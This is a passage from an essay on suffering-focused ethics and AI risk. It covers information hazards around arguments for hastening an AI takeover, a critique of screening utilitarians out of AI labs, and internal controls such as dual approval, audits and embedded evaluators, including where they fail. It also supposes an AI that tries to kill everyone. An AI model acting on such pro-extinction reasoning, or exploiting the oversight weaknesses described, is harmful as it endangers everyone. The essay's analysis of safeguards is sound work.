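EAF said in its defence that it had a responsibility to the public. If its writing convinced people to care about s-risks, it wanted them to share its commitment against violence too. It admitted that it should have asked for feedback more systematically and published the guidelines sooner. It made them public at the end of the year.

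Knutsson doubts that fear of violence fully explains the guidelines, since several people behind them have promoted moral views that might call for killing and replacing everyone. Beckstead's warning about crude consequentialism partly answers this, because he addresses it to his own side. But EAF's guidelines discourage writing that the future will be bad, while his don't discourage writing that it will be wonderful. A commenter on EAF's review similarly complained that people who give happiness and suffering equal weight already have reason to care about s-risks, so mentioning these risks is a small concession, whereas suffering-focused writers had to help make the case against their own values. EAF replied that both documents recommend honest and balanced writing, that balance makes the suffering-focused case more convincing, and that most of the feedback had been positive.

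The commenter is right that the bargain was uneven, and EAF could probably get much of the benefit without discouraging pessimism. Suppose that among 1,000 readers, 20% expect a bad future, 5% would act alone against everyone else's wishes, and 50% take ideas very literally. If these traits are unrelated, about five readers have all three. Halving the number of people willing to act alone would reduce this to two or three, just as halving the number of pessimists would, but without requiring anyone to keep quiet about a prediction that might be true. EAF says it already discourages people from acting alone and expects some to do so anyway. That is a reason to try harder, and perhaps to be careful with pessimistic writing, but a weak reason to avoid the subject.

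### Whether discussing the worry spreads it

Even a careful refutation of the argument for hastening a takeover has to explain the argument. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. This includes the risk from sharing a general idea without any details, and from drawing attention to something people already know. The argument for hastening a takeover may be unsound, but it is true that some people have found it tempting, and learning this might encourage someone who had thought they were alone.

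Torres has written openly for years about who might want to destroy the world, but subtitled a 2018 paper on agential risks and information hazards "An Unavoidable but Dangerous Topic?" Biologists face a similar problem with research that could help someone make a weapon. *Information hazards in biotechnology* recommends thinking about the danger before the work begins, considering how much the information would help good and bad actors, and releasing it in the way that most disadvantages bad actors.

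By these standards, a laboratory method is much more worth keeping secret than a moral argument. The method may have taken years to develop, whereas anyone who accepts strict negative utilitarianism and has heard that AI might kill everyone could think of the argument in an afternoon. Parts of the argument are also already in print. R. N. Smart published the moral premise in 1958, and Torres named negative utilitarians as a possible threat in a magazine in 2016. In a 2025 bioethics journal article, *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres asked whether such an extinction would be bad. If careful writers avoided the subject, the idea would still circulate, but with fewer of the objections to it.

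Publicity about hastening is safer where the idea is already familiar, as on philosophy forums, than in front of a huge audience that has never considered it. Suppose 100,000 people read a careful article about hastening. Fifty already found the argument tempting, and the article changes the minds of ten. Most of the others had never heard of it, and three of them are tempted despite the objections. The number of tempted people falls by seven. If only five readers had been tempted beforehand and the article dissuaded one but still tempted three others, the number would have risen by two. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

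Publicity also helps prevent disasters. Critch and Tsimerman publicly describe futures in which all humans are killed, in the hope of building support for preventing them. Torres wants scholars and governments to study which people, groups or states might misuse dangerous technology. A company that has never heard of a threat is less likely to prepare for it, but it can prepare without anyone publishing instructions for defeating its safeguards. Someone who finds a weakness should tell the people who can fix it, and publishing the details can usually wait until they have.

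Vollmer and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive writing privately among researchers, and say EAF raised awareness of s-risks this way. Private sharing works better for technical weaknesses than for moral arguments. Knutsson's reaction to learning that others had privately agreed on which ideas to promote in public shows the risk. A suffering-focused writer who already suspects that opponents want to silence them may see such an agreement as proof and become less willing to cooperate.

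### Keeping people out because of their beliefs

An AI Frontiers essay goes much further than guidelines, saying the government shouldn't let extreme beliefs guide AI development, especially those that recommend human extinction. AI companies now depend on talented people, some of whom are utilitarians, but the companies will need this talent less as AI systems do more of the research. The essay suggests that the US government could then block the influence of "utilitarian insider threats". It doesn't explain how officials would identify these people or whether those identified would lose their jobs or only their say in certain decisions.

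The essay is about total utilitarians, but a rule against pro-extinction beliefs would apply even more directly to strict negative utilitarians. The rule would also treat Benatar, who favours extinction but rejects killing, like someone who planned to kill everyone.

Such a rule might exclude thousands of harmless people for every dangerous one it catches. Suppose that 2,000 of the 20,000 people who work closely with advanced AI hold one of the forbidden beliefs, and that two of them would act on it. When officials ask everyone about their beliefs, 80% of the harmless believers answer honestly. The two dangerous ones have more to hide, so each has only a 20% chance of being caught. The officials would exclude about 1,600 people and catch 0.4 dangerous ones on average, or one for every 4,000 people excluded.

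Officials could rely on people's friends and past connections instead of their answers, as the essay largely does when it describes utilitarian influence at AI companies. This would make lying less useful, but it would also flag many people who don't hold the belief. If 5% of the other 18,000 had suspicious connections, officials would wrongly suspect another 900. They would still miss anyone who reached the belief alone through reading, and anyone who might cause a disaster for other reasons, such as a grudge or an accelerationist's love of intelligence.

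Screening would also make dangerous people harder to notice. Some accelerationists may already keep quiet to protect their careers, and utilitarians would have the same reason to hide their views if the government excluded them. Colleagues would then notice fewer warning signs and have fewer chances to argue. According to the essay, perhaps none of the people it discusses would endorse human extinction, so screening would probably affect mostly people who pose no threat.

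The strongest argument for the proposal is that AI will affect everyone and most people reject utilitarianism, so a small group of utilitarians shouldn't decide what kind of future everyone gets. This is a good reason for the public to have a say in the values AI systems follow and for companies to explain how they choose those values, but a poor reason to control what employees believe. A democracy can set the rules for a power plant without asking its engineers about moral philosophy. Freedom of thought matters most to people whose beliefs the majority dislikes. If officials could exclude utilitarians because most voters reject their views, a later government could use the same power against religious believers or people who care about animals.

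A company can still reasonably refuse access to a person who announces that they would release a dangerous AI to end suffering, because that person has described a plan. It could also refuse someone who made the same threat for money. The decision is harder when someone only defends an idea in the abstract. It is fairer to ask such people what they would do, and to give nobody enough unchecked power to do it, than to guess their intentions from their philosophy.

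### Safeguards that don't depend on motive

In 2023, Torres proposed combining the study of people who would destroy the world with the researcher Luke Kemp's approach of identifying who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe happened. That might be an organisation whose members all wanted humanity to survive but took too many risks. Safeguards that work regardless of motive could help against both such an organisation and a person who wants everyone dead.

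Internal controls limit what one employee can do alone. A company can require a second person to approve important decisions about its most capable systems, keep records that nobody can quietly change, and send safety results to several people at once. Outside auditors can check whether the company follows these rules. Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company, can examine systems and decisions more closely than auditors who visit occasionally.

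Suppose one employee must decide whether to stop the release of a dangerous system. If there is a 0.1% chance that the employee wants a disaster and a 1% chance that they miss the danger, the chance that they let the system through is 1.1%. Perfect screening for bad motives would reduce this to 1%. Requiring approval from a second employee with the same chances of failure would reduce it to about 0.012%, or roughly one in 8,000, if their failures were independent. The second approval helps far more than perfect screening because most of the risk comes from mistakes.

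In practice, two colleagues may fail for the same reason. If half of all mistakes come from a faulty test that both trust, the chance that both wrongly approve is about 0.5%, and a third colleague who relied on the same test would hardly reduce it. This is the main argument for having outsiders run their own tests. Outsiders are also less likely to share the company's deadline or its confidence in its own work.

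Torres has also considered moral bioenhancement, an idea discussed by philosophers including Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, which would use drugs or genetic engineering to make people more empathetic and fair. Torres sees no apparent connection between good character and avoiding mistakes, so kinder employees might be just as careless. More empathy might not even help with negative utilitarians, since a person who wants to end all suffering may already feel other people's pain too strongly. Requiring a second approval works regardless of whether an employee is kind, cruel or careless.

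These safeguards are weakest against the people who control them, such as a chief executive who may be able to change the rules. In Critch and Tsimerman's terms, internal controls are better at stopping omnicide by an individual than by an institution. Auditors help only if they can see what matters, report it to someone outside the company and lose nothing by giving bad news, since an auditor whose income depends on the company may be tempted to overlook problems. Embedded evaluators see more, but they may come to think like the people they work with. They also have access themselves, so the same controls have to apply to them.

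Strict controls cost money through delays and duplicated work, and a company that adopts them may fall behind one that doesn't. If the less careful company then builds the most powerful system, the other company's controls may achieve little, so controls work better when all leading developers adopt them. Controls can also wrong people if they turn into constant surveillance of private conversations. But requiring two signatures for every important decision is not an accusation against anyone, and the record of who agreed to what protects honest employees from later suspicion.

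### A voice in what AI is aligned to

Safeguards limit the damage a suffering-focused person could do to an AI project, but such a person may also have useful advice for its developers. They are more likely than most to ask how an AI could cause outcomes worse than death, and whether its developers have considered beings that can't object to their treatment. Beckstead's guidelines recommend discussing approaches to alignment that would be especially good at reducing harm, at least with audiences open to unusual ideas. He put this recommendation in bold because it was so important to EAF.

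Some evidence suggests that AI researchers find such discussions worthwhile. In May 2019, EAF held a workshop near San Francisco on preventing bad outcomes from AI, with 21 researchers from organisations including OpenAI and DeepMind. According to EAF's review, they rated attending as about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. These ratings may be too high, because people who accept a workshop invitation are likely to be interested already and EAF collected the ratings itself. Still, the workshop shows that the two sides, who had worked together very little until 2018, could discuss safety despite their disagreement about values.

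A developer with 200 safety researchers could start by asking one of them to spend half their time on how its systems might cause extreme suffering, which would take only 0.25% of the team's effort. That person could consult suffering-focused researchers, check plans for near misses and propose fail-safe measures. Most of this work would also be useful to people with other values.

Suffering-focused people could also comment on the values a developer gives its systems. AI Frontiers recommends commonsense morality, and in particular a theory called Eigenism, which says people should care about others in proportion to how closely they are connected. This would give humans a strong reason not to let AIs replace them, but it could give very little weight to wild animals, or to artificial minds with no ties to anyone. The essay says people can still have empathy for strangers, and a suffering-focused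 critic would ask how well that empathy would protect a billion digital minds.

Developers can give negative utilitarians a voice in how AI is designed without giving them control over it. An AI that followed strict negative utilitarianism might try to kill everyone, so no developer should build one to please a minority. People with suffering-focused views can reasonably ask for protection against the worst outcomes and for an honest hearing, while everyone else keeps their hope of a long and happy future. Developers should offer that protection and hearing because the concerns are reasonable, and never in exchange for a promise not to sabotage their work.

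Half a researcher's time won't satisfy someone who would accept only an empty universe. But it might satisfy many others who fear future suffering, and they could become the colleagues most likely to recognise that person's reasoning and object to it.
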